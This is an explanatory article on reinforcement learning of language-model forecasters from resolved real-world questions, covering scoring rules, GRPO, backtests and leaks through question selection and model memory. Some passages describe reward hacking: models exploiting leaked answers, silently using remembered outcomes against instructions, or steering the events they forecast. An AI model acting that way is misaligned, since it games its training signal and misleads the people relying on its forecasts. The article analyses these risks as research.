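# Risks in training language models with rewards from resolved real-world forecasts

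## How a resolved forecast becomes a training reward

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for a future event when asked. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to make those probabilities more accurate through reinforcement learning. In this form of training, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. To train a model to forecast, the trainers can ask it whether something will happen, find out whether it did, and reward the model for having put a high probability on what happened. A reward that depends on how a forecasted event turned out is an outcome reward.

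Training a model with rewards from resolved forecasts takes few resources and has produced real gains. However, the reward teaches forecasting only if the model cannot see the answer beforehand, the recorded answer is correct, and the model cannot cause the outcome. These conditions are easy to break, and they matter because of how the reward is calculated and how training uses it.

### Questions, dates and outcomes

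Unlike an ordinary question about the future, a forecasting question comes with resolution criteria, the rules for deciding its answer. Without them, two careful readers of the same news could disagree about whether the event had happened. For example, one question given to the models in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) asks whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire agreement before March 1, 2026. Authorised representatives of both governments must sign a written document, and official sources or major international news outlets must confirm it. An informal understanding or one side's announcement of a pause in the fighting does not count.

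The question also has dates, which *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with an example about the rocket company SpaceX. On December 12, 2023, someone asks whether SpaceX will launch a spacecraft into orbit and return it by June 2024. The date of asking is the forecast cutoff, and the forecaster may not receive any information from after it. On March 14, 2024, the answer turns out to be yes. The official determination of the answer is the resolution, and the person, platform or other model that makes it is the resolver. The model in the example has a knowledge cutoff of November 30, 2023, so its training data supposedly contain nothing later. A trainer working in 2025 knows the answer, but the model's training data should not contain it, so the model can still be asked for a forecast.

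Questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet money on events, from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, and increasingly from language models. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used one model to write up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles and a second model to check and repair them. This left 52,183 of the roughly 745,000 candidate questions.

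Forecasting questions attract trainers because nobody has to write the answers. Reinforcement learning has worked well on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer immediately. Most questions about the world can't be checked this way, so trainers usually rely on human graders or a second model acting as judge. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) points out that the passage of time supplies "labels that require no annotation". It also argues that a judge model that sees only what the forecaster saw can pass its own blind spots on to the forecaster, whereas an outcome adds evidence that did not exist when the forecast was made.

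The reward can also be based on something other than the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training on questions that resolved after they were written, but its reinforcement learning reward comes from a judge model that grades the reasoning against a rubric. Another possible target is a market price. The forum post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* reports that training on prices from busy markets quickly improved performance on those markets' questions but carried over poorly to others. Its author suspects that the model had learned to look for a good forecast online, which fails on questions that few people have discussed.

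### Why the score favours honest probabilities

The reward has to turn a probability and a yes-or-no outcome into a number. Write p for the reported probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not. The most common choice is the Brier score:

(p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. Since training maximises reward, trainers use the negative of the Brier score as the reward. The main alternative is the log score, which, for a forecast probability p, equals ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not. Higher log scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

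Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually has grounds for. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Let q be the chance of the event given what the forecaster knows. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

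q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so the report does not affect it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Reporting q is therefore the unique best policy.

If an event has a true chance of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as reporting 0.5. The log score, where higher is better, ranks the two reports the same way, with an expected −0.61 for 0.7 and −0.76 for 0.9. The honest report therefore scores better on average, but the inflated one scores better whenever the event happens (a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.09), which is 70% of the time.

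The Brier score's penalty for a confident error can never exceed 1, while the log score's penalty grows without limit as the probability placed on the actual outcome approaches zero. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (Thinking Machines, March 2026), the forecasting company Mantic reports that training was more stable with the Brier score and suggests this may be because the score is bounded. The choice seems to have little effect on accuracy. When Turtel and colleagues trained the same model on the same questions under five proper scores, the Brier-trained version ended with a Brier score of 0.1648 and the log-trained version with 0.1653. The log-trained version was somewhat better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often events happened. The comparison used only one training run per score, so small differences between the versions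 mean little.

### One training step

The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model produces several rollouts, each with its own reasoning and final probability. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program scores each rollout's final probability against the outcome, then subtracts the group's average score to get the rollout's advantage. The update makes every word in the rollout, including the reasoning, slightly more likely in future if the advantage is positive and slightly less likely if it is negative. The program does not grade the reasoning separately, so whether the update reinforces it depends on how well the final probability scored.

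Suppose four rollouts on one question produce forecasts of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.36, with a mean of −0.155. The table gives the advantages for both outcomes and their average when the true chance of the event is 0.7.

| Report | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it does not | Average at a true chance of 0.7 |
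|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 |
| 0.7 | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.035 |
| 0.6 | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.025 |
| 0.4 | −0.205 | +0.295 | −0.055 |

Each update favours the highest forecast probability if the event happens and the lowest if it doesn't. Only the average over many similar questions favours 0.7, so this kind of training needs thousands of questions. Chandak and colleagues complain that yes-or-no questions make noisy rewards, because bad reasoning gets the right answer half the time. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single realised outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises it. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* answers by comparing this to ordinary language-model training, where a model sometimes loses credit for a good next-word prediction because the text contains a typo, but many small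 updates average out such accidents. The comparison is fair for random noise, but averaging does not remove errors that all point the same way.

Subtracting the group mean removes luck that all the rollouts share. If something very unlikely happens, every rollout scores badly, and without the subtraction the update would make all of them less likely. The subtraction also preserves the incentive that the proper score provides. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a group of G rollouts, the expected update is exactly (1 − 1/G) times what it would be without the subtraction. Given the outcome, the other rollouts' scores are independent of this rollout's words, so subtracting them doesn't change the expected update. The rollout's own score makes up 1/G of the mean, so subtracting the mean removes that fraction of it. With four rollouts, the expected update shrinks by a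 quarter and keeps its direction. The original GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores, but most forecasting projects drop this step because it can cause overconfidence.

### Backtests and live questions

Nearly all of this training uses backtests, in which trainers take events that have already resolved and ask the model about them as if it were an earlier date. Trainers do this for speed. Chandak and colleagues judge that waiting for events is too slow for training, and a stock of resolved questions lets a group run an experiment immediately and repeat it with other settings. To recreate the earlier date, trainers have to choose questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff and withhold every document from after the forecast cutoff. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for a model that does its own searching. It uses 2,113 training questions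 from Polymarket, each with a forecast cutoff between 7 and 90 days before resolution, all later than the underlying model's release, and it filters search results by date.

Live forecasting, in which events are still open when the model answers, avoids the reconstruction. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that works this way. At 20:00 each day the system collects questions that should resolve the following day. The model must search the web at least once before it gives a probability, and the system stores the whole rollout. At 20:30 the next evening a program looks up the answers, attaches the rewards to the stored rollouts and updates the model. With 500 questions a day for eight days, three small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration. On average,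 35.65% of the questions had no answer that the system could retrieve in time, and these were discarded. The search tool could also reach prediction-market sites, so the models may have partly learned to look up the odds.

A daily loop suits questions that resolve overnight. For longer horizons, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes a compromise its author used in an Oxford thesis. Background material is collected while the questions are open, and the model is trained some months later, once the answers are in. The model then works from a summary of fixed size, and performance levelled off at a point that depended on that size. The author later built a simulated internet from archived pages and trained DeepSeek V3.1, a large open model, to search it. In March 2026 one version entered live Metaculus competitions and won a few hundred dollars, which is modest evidence that skill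 acquired on backtests carries over to open questions.

### What the training has achieved

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) reported the first result at scale in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 machine-written ones. They used each question once, in date order, and included news headlines from before the forecast date in the prompt. They then tested the model on 1,265 further Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question resolved. Training improved the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190, closing about two fifths of the gap to the market price at the same moment, which scored 0.151. OpenAI's o1, a far larger model, scored 0.202. The 0.190 pools seven samples per question. With only the 10,000 market questions and no pooling, the same algorithm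 reached 0.199.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 machine-written questions, with the log score as reward and four rollouts per question. On 293 human-written Metaculus questions, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Pooling seven forecasts from the untrained model gave only 0.239, and an untrained model seven times larger scored 0.211. The initial 0.247 is barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% to every question. A model that starts there can improve a lot just by correcting its miscalibration, and its calibration error did fall by half.

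In the five-score comparison, training taught the model something beyond the base rate. This needed checking because most forecasting questions resolve to no, so a model might learn little more than to say no more often. The answer was yes for 28.5% of the 965 test questions, so a forecaster who said 28.5% every time would have a Brier score of 0.204 (lower is better). The untrained model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.186, and the Brier-trained version scored 0.165.

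Mantic trained the same gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, each with background research prepared in advance. It tested the model on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025, using a log score rescaled so that forecasting 50% on every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Forecasting 18.8% on every question, the rate of yes answers in the previous tournament, scores 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best frontier model in the comparison. Without the prepared research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only 3 points. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so some came after the tournament. The test questions were new to the model, but later news in the training material could have helped it answer them.

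More recent systems also learn to do the research. Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet starts from the open model GLM-4.5-Air and trains on 1,028 Polymarket events. It forecasts most of them at several dates before they resolve, which makes 3,965 tasks, and each time it searches a news archive that ends on the forecast date. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on the Forecast-Dojo benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX. These scores look much worse than the ones above only because they are on a different scale. Many of the questions have more than two possible answers, and the score adds up the squared errors over all of them. Spreading probability evenly over K answers therefore scores 1 − 1/K (*Forecast-Dojo*, 2026), which averaged 0.771 and 0.680 on the two test sets.

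Ye and colleagues also split a searching forecaster's expected loss, relative to the best forecast from everything published by the forecast date, into exactly two parts. The information gap is between that forecast and the best forecast from the articles the model actually found. The reporting gap is between the best forecast from those articles and the probability the model reports. Suppose the articles leave two situations equally likely, one in which the full record supports 0.9 and one in which it supports 0.5. The best forecast from those articles is then 0.7. If the model reports 0.8, the information gap under the ordinary Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04, the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01, and the total expected loss is 0.05.

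To see which gap training had narrowed, the researchers gave the articles found by the trained and untrained models to several readers that could not search. AlphaBet's articles improved every reader's score by 0.011 to 0.016. When both models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into a probability, and over half of that part appeared even when the readers got no articles.

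The newest result, also from Mantic, appears in Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (November 24, 2026), which describes a searching agent trained from the model Inkling 2 Small. On 200 held-out questions, the agent was roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. AI forecasting systems in general now match strong human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Outcome rewards do not fully explain this progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, attributes the top results mostly to specialised systems with forecasting software built around a model, and Mantic beat most professionals in a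 late-2025 tournament before it had trained any model.

### Three requirements

The properness proof holds for any q, p and y, but whether it applies to a real training run depends on what they stand for.

The outcome must not leak to the model before it answers. In the proof, q is the chance of the event given what the forecaster knows. If an article from after the cutoff gets into the prompt, q moves close to 0 or 1, and so does the best report. The score is still proper, but it now rewards the model for finding the answer. Ye and colleagues state this requirement in their Proposition 1, which assumes "no outcome leakage beyond the admissible dated information" to show that maximising the reward is the same as minimising the two gaps. Formally, nothing the model retrieves or carries over in its notes may reveal more about the outcome than the dated archive does.

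For the reward to be correct, the y in the formula must match what happened, and the formula must remain a proper score throughout training. In *Future-as-Label*, the resolver is a separate, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads later news and never sees the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues discard cases it cannot resolve confidently and argue that its remaining mistakes only add noise. This is true if the mistakes are random, but if they are systematic, the model being trained can learn to reproduce them.

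The outcome must not depend on the forecaster. The proof varies p while holding q fixed, which is invalid if the report, or anything else the model does, changes the chance of the event. The model could then reduce the term q(1 − q), which honest reporting alone cannot do. For an event with a chance of 0.7, this term is 0.21, and a forecaster able to push the chance up to 0.95 would reduce it to about 0.05. The papers mostly take independence for granted. *Future-as-Label* describes its outcomes as "independent of the model" and does not test feedback after deployment. Ye and colleagues assume in an appendix that the distribution of outcomes "does not depend on the forecasting policy".

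The assumption that a forecast does not affect the outcome is mostly safe for the experiments in these papers, since a model cannot alter an election that took place last year. But in such backtests the answer already exists, so it can leak to the model. With live questions the answer cannot leak because it does not exist yet, but the forecast could in principle affect the event. Han and colleagues' models had little room to do so, because they only searched the web and their forecasts were stored until the next evening. A model with more tools, or with readers who act on its forecasts, would have more room to influence events.

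## Leaks through the choice and wording of questions

In a backtest, temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast cutoff reaches the model. The outcome may appear in the model's original training data or in a document it finds by searching. Even if it has seen neither, the model can sometimes deduce the answer because someone chose or wrote the question after learning the outcome, which is called logical leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can already grade the answer, and by 2035 only a discovery could have settled the question, so the answer must be yes. Neither a strict knowledge cutoff nor a carefully dated archive prevents this kind of deduction.

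### Keeping only resolved questions

A trainer needs outcomes, so the natural first step is to discard questions that have not resolved yet. This does no harm with elections, because the result arrives on a known date whoever wins. It can do harm with the many forecasting questions about whether something will happen by a deadline, because these can resolve yes at any time but usually resolve no only when the deadline passes.

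Suppose someone writes 100 questions about whether various events will happen within two years. Each event has a 30% chance of happening in that time and a 15% chance of happening in the first year. After one year, about 15 questions have resolved yes and the rest are still open. A trainer who collects the resolved questions at that point gets only questions whose answer is yes. After two years, all 100 have resolved, about 30 of them yes and 70 no.

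The honest forecast for each question was 30%. Over the full set it has an expected Brier score of 0.21, but on the 15 early questions it scores 0.49, far worse than answering 50% every time. Answering 100% scores a perfect 0. The scoring rule is proper and the outcomes are correct, yet the reward favours certainty. In general, if a trainer collects questions on date D, the best forecast for a question in the collection is

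P(yes by D) / [P(yes by D) + P(no by D)],

where each term is the chance that the question has resolved that way by then. In the example this is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0) = 1.

The effect is harder to notice in a mixed collection. If the trainer adds 100 questions with a one-year deadline and a 15% chance each, the collection has 115 resolved questions, of which 30 resolved yes. The share that resolved yes is 26%, while the honest forecasts average 17%, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster would seem to underestimate the probability of events by nine percentage points.

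*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) found this distortion in Metaculus data. Of 2,018 events that had resolved as of August 2024, 35 had a scheduled resolution date still in the future. One such question asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 events raised the frequency of yes answers for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. That overall shift is small, but all 35 questions resolved yes, so a model trained on them alone would get no examples of a no answer.

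Paleka and colleagues' main example runs in the opposite direction. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in September 2022, so the question resolved no, and a tester in 2025 might well include it. A forecaster might know that she was born in April 1926 but know nothing about events after 2021. By 2025, the question could have resolved only if she had died, because she would not have turned 100 until April 2026. If the forecaster knows that the test is taking place in 2025 and contains only resolved questions, it can deduce that she died before her hundredth birthday, but not when or how.

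The deduction depends on the date of the test. A forecaster that believes it is 2021 and that the question is still open can use only her age and health. In a test held in 2027, either answer could have been confirmed, so the presence of the question would reveal nothing. Even an uncertain guess about the date can change the best forecast. Suppose the forecaster would give her a 40% chance of reaching 100 based on her age and health alone but, having seen the question, is 80% sure that the test predates April 2026. Its best forecast is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. In training, a model may learn from rewards that questions with distant deadlines tend to resolve a certain way, without needing to reason about dates.

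Removing easy questions can also introduce a selection effect. *Forecast-Dojo*, a training and testing environment built from Polymarket events, drops events for which the market gave the actual outcome a very high probability, which works out to an average above roughly 95%. If the market puts 100 events at 97% until shortly before they resolve, about 97 of them will happen, and the filter will remove them as trivial. The three or so that do not happen will stay in, because the market gave the actual outcome only 3%. The favourite therefore loses in every event that remains from this group. The model does not see the market price, but it can often tell from the news which events look almost certain, and the reward would teach it to bet against them. Removing every event with a near-certain favourite, whether or not the favourite won, would avoid this.

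### Writing questions from the news

Logical leakage also arises when trainers have a language model write questions from news articles published after the forecast cutoff, because these articles are a biased sample of what might have happened. For example, a newspaper reports that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. Unless the trainers correct for this, the answer to most yes-or-no questions written from articles will be yes.

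The questions also tend to contain details that nobody could have thought to ask about beforehand. In a dataset by Dai and colleagues, Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Another was about whether a recall of apple juice would grow to cover multiple brands and 133,500 cases. A forecaster would normally give such an event a probability close to zero, because so many specific things would have to happen, but one who suspects that the question came from a news report would say yes and usually be right.

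Questions written from news articles can also introduce survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be observed. If a company shuts down in early 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a model that writes questions from later articles is unlikely to produce any about the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. That question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the answer would have been zero. A training set built from news therefore contains too few failed companies, and a model trained on it could learn to underestimate the risk of failure.

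Sometimes a question's text reveals its answer. When Chandak and colleagues built their training set, OpenForesight, they instructed the question-writing model not to reveal the answers, but more than 40% of the questions that passed selection still contained them.

A trainer who relies on articles can also misjudge when an answer became available. *FutureSim* (2026), a test that replays news day by day, gives the example of a question about which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. GPT-5.5 with web search concluded that the answer, Mexico, had been clear since November 11, 2025, when Canada had just lost its measles-free status and only two other countries were close to losing theirs. A model asked this seemingly fair question in February 2026 would need to look up the answer rather than forecast it.

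### How common the leaks were

Paleka and colleagues checked several published datasets for these problems. A 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues contained questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. At least 3.8% of them had resolved early and needed no forecasting, such as whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%.

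The auditors measured how many of Dai and colleagues' news-based questions a model could answer correctly without forecasting. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions and tested it on the later ones. It received no articles and could not have known about the events. It was right on more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions, which were balanced so that guessing would score 50%. It also reached up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%. The same method scored only 55% on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, another prediction platform, so most of the shortcuts seem to come from how the news questions were written. When the auditors rebuilt the four-option dataset with a newer model and improved instructions, DeBERTa's score fell to 55%, still well above guessing.

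The auditors also judged that over 90% of Dai and colleagues' questions were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this estimate subjective. They don't claim to have proved that leaks inflated any published result, and they note that the ranking of models may still hold if every model benefits equally. That is less reassuring for training, because a model can learn a shortcut that raises its reward.

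These datasets are now old, and researchers designed several newer ones with the audit's findings in mind. But safeguards vary widely, and test sets tend to have better ones than training sets.

### Remedies and what they cost

The direct remedy for selection on resolved questions is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of collection, which in practice means that its deadline must have passed. In the example of 100 questions, the trainer would have to wait for the second year to end. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues name the problem and apply this rule to their test questions. They list the rule among the extra precautions for the test set, so they apparently did not apply it to their training questions.

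The rule requires a long wait when the horizon is long. Lehmann's example is a set of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, published in 2008, which nobody can evaluate properly until 2038. A trainer can sometimes shorten the deadline. Asking whether each of the 100 events would happen within one year gives 15 yeses and 85 noes immediately, provided that the new deadline does not depend on when each event happened. Lehmann recommends collecting a probability for each period, rather than one for the whole horizon, so that the periods that have ended can be scored. Mantic's system, which Thinking Machines described in March 2026, already produces forecasts in a suitable form. The model gives a probability distribution over when the event will next occur, and software uses it to calculate the chance that the event occurs before the deadline.

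Two recent training sets filter by closing date. *Forecast-Dojo* admits a training event only if it opened and closed between June 2025 and the end of February 2026. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe, keeps only events that closed before October 20, 2025. These filters remove the selection effect only if they use the scheduled closing date. Otherwise, a market that closes as soon as its event happens can pass the filter, while similar markets whose events haven't happened yet are excluded. *Forecasting with RL* also shows the model the closing time. In its example, a football match, the time is 21:06:41 and a fraction of a second, which looks like the moment when the market actually closed. This reveals nothing useful about a match, but for a question with a December deadline, a closing time in September would be a strong hint that the event had happened.

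Another remedy is to write questions using only text from before the forecast cutoff, so that the writer cannot know which events will make the news. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, did this in real time for a test set. Between September 27 and October 2, 2025, their system wrote 14,073 questions that had to resolve between October 15 and the end of the year. Filters for quality and duplicates reduced them to 1,499 before anyone knew the answers. When the team resolved them in January 2026, 29% were yes and 71% were no, close to the usual split on Metaculus. The team had to wait more than three months for the results, and the questions had a horizon of at most three months.

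In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues avoid the wait by doing the same thing in an archive. They freeze a collection of news at a past date and have a model write questions from it, which the resolver can answer at once from later news. Mantic says it generated its training questions with a similar pipeline. Information about the answers could leak into these questions in two ways. If the model that writes them has a later knowledge cutoff than the archive, it may remember what happened and write about that. Also, news reports usually cover events that happened but may not mention ones that didn't, so discarding the questions that the resolver finds unclear could again leave too many with the answer "yes".

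Trainers who write questions from later news can add variants of each question with the opposite answer, for example by changing a place or a number. This balances the yes and no answers but does not make the questions natural. DeBERTa solved most of Dai and colleagues' dataset even though, according to Paleka and colleagues, the dataset already included such variants.

Chandak and colleagues instead ask open-ended questions, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. A model can no longer gain by always saying yes, although the wording still suggests that someone will be confirmed by that date. They had a second model rewrite passages that gave away the answer, which fixed about 90% of the cases, and then deleted any question in which an exact text search still found the answer. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

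Checking when each answer first became available is more expensive. *FutureSim* uses models with web search to find the earliest date on which each answer could be inferred, and it also removes questions that are too easy or that models cannot answer even with hindsight. This left 330 questions from more than 10,000 articles. Chandak and colleagues ran a similar search for their test questions but, citing cost, used the earlier of the article's publication date and a date proposed by the question-writing model for the training set. Some OpenForesight questions may therefore have answers that the news had already reported.

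*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* avoids selecting training questions by whether they have resolved, because its rubric reward does not use the outcome.

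## Leaks through what the model already remembers

Even a well-chosen question doesn't test forecasting if the model already knows the answer. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. If many articles in that collection name the winner of an election, pretraining adjusts the model's weights (its parameters) so that the model is likely to produce the winner's name when the election comes up. This can happen without the model storing any particular article. When a trainer later asks the model to forecast the same election, the weights favour the right answer, and the model receives the outcome reward as if it had predicted the result.

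After pretraining, developers tune the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, often with newer data. Sarkar and Vafa note in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024) that Meta's Llama 2 had pretraining data up to September 2022 and tuning data up to July 2023. They add that even old text can reveal later outcomes if someone selected it with hindsight. Survivorship bias, for example, affects pretraining data as well as questions. A model pretrained only on news about companies that still exist will overrate small companies, because they are more likely than large ones to close after a bad quarter.

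### Why a knowledge cutoff is no guarantee

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers did not intend the cutoff to separate training data from test data. The date may cover only pretraining, and some developers, such as Mistral, give none. Developers can also put recent facts into the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. In 2025, the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

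Paleka and colleagues' main example is the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that it had no information about such a meeting. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered correctly that they met on November 15 in San Francisco. That meeting was announced only on November 8. This may not be a leak, because the press had discussed a November visit in October, and the researchers concede that the model could have guessed the date.

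*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured cutoffs more systematically. It asked dozens of models 1,713 questions about hard-to-guess events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death, and looked for points where the answers suddenly got worse. GPT-4o's answers got worse at the end of October 2023, as its stated cutoff would suggest. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got worse a second time in April 2022, seven months after its stated cutoff of September 2021. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which both Mantic and Turtel and colleagues trained to forecast, has a stated cutoff in mid-2024, but its answers got worse earlier, from September 2023. Asking a model for its cutoff does not help either, as xAI's Grok-4 gave a date a year earlier than its developer did.

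A drop shows the date after which a model knows little, but the model may still know about a few later major events, and forecasting questions are often about such events.

More recent evidence suggests that stated cutoffs are roughly right on average. Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (January 2026) that GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its stated cutoff of September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 around the turn of 2025, close to its cutoff. But averages over many questions cannot rule out that a model knows about particular later events. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) chooses models by their cutoffs but calls this "a selection criterion, not proof", and warns that larger models remember more.

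The cutoffs keep moving. *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and January 2026 for the open model GLM-5.3. To test eight models fairly, it could use only studies that first appeared after June 2026.

Trainers also have to compare the model's training cutoff with the date a question opens, rather than the date it resolves. Suppose a question opens in January and resolves in June, and the model's training data run to the end of March. The data don't reveal the outcome, but they include almost three months of news that the model shouldn't have when it makes its forecast. *WorldReasoner* (2026) therefore excludes a question for any model whose cutoff falls after the question opened. Without this filter, models with recent cutoffs could look much better at forecasting than they are, even without a search tool.

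### Asking for the unpredictable

An accurate forecast of a past event could come from memory or from skill. Sarkar and Vafa separate the two by choosing events that skill cannot predict. They write an outcome Y as

Y = μ(X) + ε,

where X is the permitted information, μ(X) is the best forecast anyone could make from it, and ε is the remainder. By definition, nothing in X helps to predict ε. If a model's forecasts correlate with ε, the model must be using information from outside X.

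In one test, Llama 2 was given the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked to predict each company's risks for 2020. It was told to consider only information available at the time. The term "COVID-19" did not exist yet, but it appeared in 6.8% of the answers.

In another test, the model had to pick the winners of US House elections from the candidates' biographies. In races decided by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, which should be close to coin tosses, it was right 70–80% of the time. This suggests that the model remembered the results, unless the biographies, which the researchers downloaded later, hinted at the winner.

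A failed test shows that the model has seen information from after the forecast date, but a model that passes may still remember events the tests did not cover.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Trainers could use decades of past events if instructions could make a model forget the outcomes, but instructions only partly work. When Sarkar and Vafa removed the instruction to consider only information from the time, mentions of COVID-19 rose from 6.8% to 12.2%, so the instruction had prevented a little under half of them. Hiding names and dates is also unreliable. After researchers deleted company names from earnings calls, GPT-4 could still identify the company in 70% of the calls.

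Li and colleagues told nine models to forecast 477 Metaculus questions using only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after. Human forecasters' early forecasts were about equally accurate on the two sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so the models' forecasts should have been too if the instruction worked. It closed only 48% of the gap between the sets. The models still scored better on the older questions, by 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three trained to reason at length. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers those events heavily.

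Comparing models with different cutoffs provided another check. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 came before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two were about equally good on questions whose answers neither could have remembered.

The recall was sometimes obvious. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. But the recall usually wasn't visible. The gap remained even though an automated check found no forbidden information in over 98% of the instructed models' reasoning.

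Instructing the model not to use outcomes it remembers changes what it writes, but doesn't remove those outcomes from its weights. Training would even work against the instruction, because a rollout that uses a remembered outcome without saying so gets a higher reward than one that follows the instruction.

### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measure how much of a forecast's stated reasoning depends on later information. Their method splits the reasoning into single claims and finds the earliest date on which each claim could have been public knowledge. It then gives each claim a weight φ, known as its Shapley value: the change in the prediction score when the claim is added to the others, averaged over every order in which the claims could be added. With ℓ = 1 for a leaked claim and ℓ = 0 for any other, the leakage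 rate is

Σ|φ|ℓ / Σ|φ|.

If three claims have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 and only the first leaked, the rate is 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

The same researchers built TimeSPEC, a filter that applies these checks during forecasting. The model searches for older material and drafts a forecast, and a supervising program checks every claim in the draft. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which the supervisor also checks. A final step produces the forecast using only the question and the approved claims.

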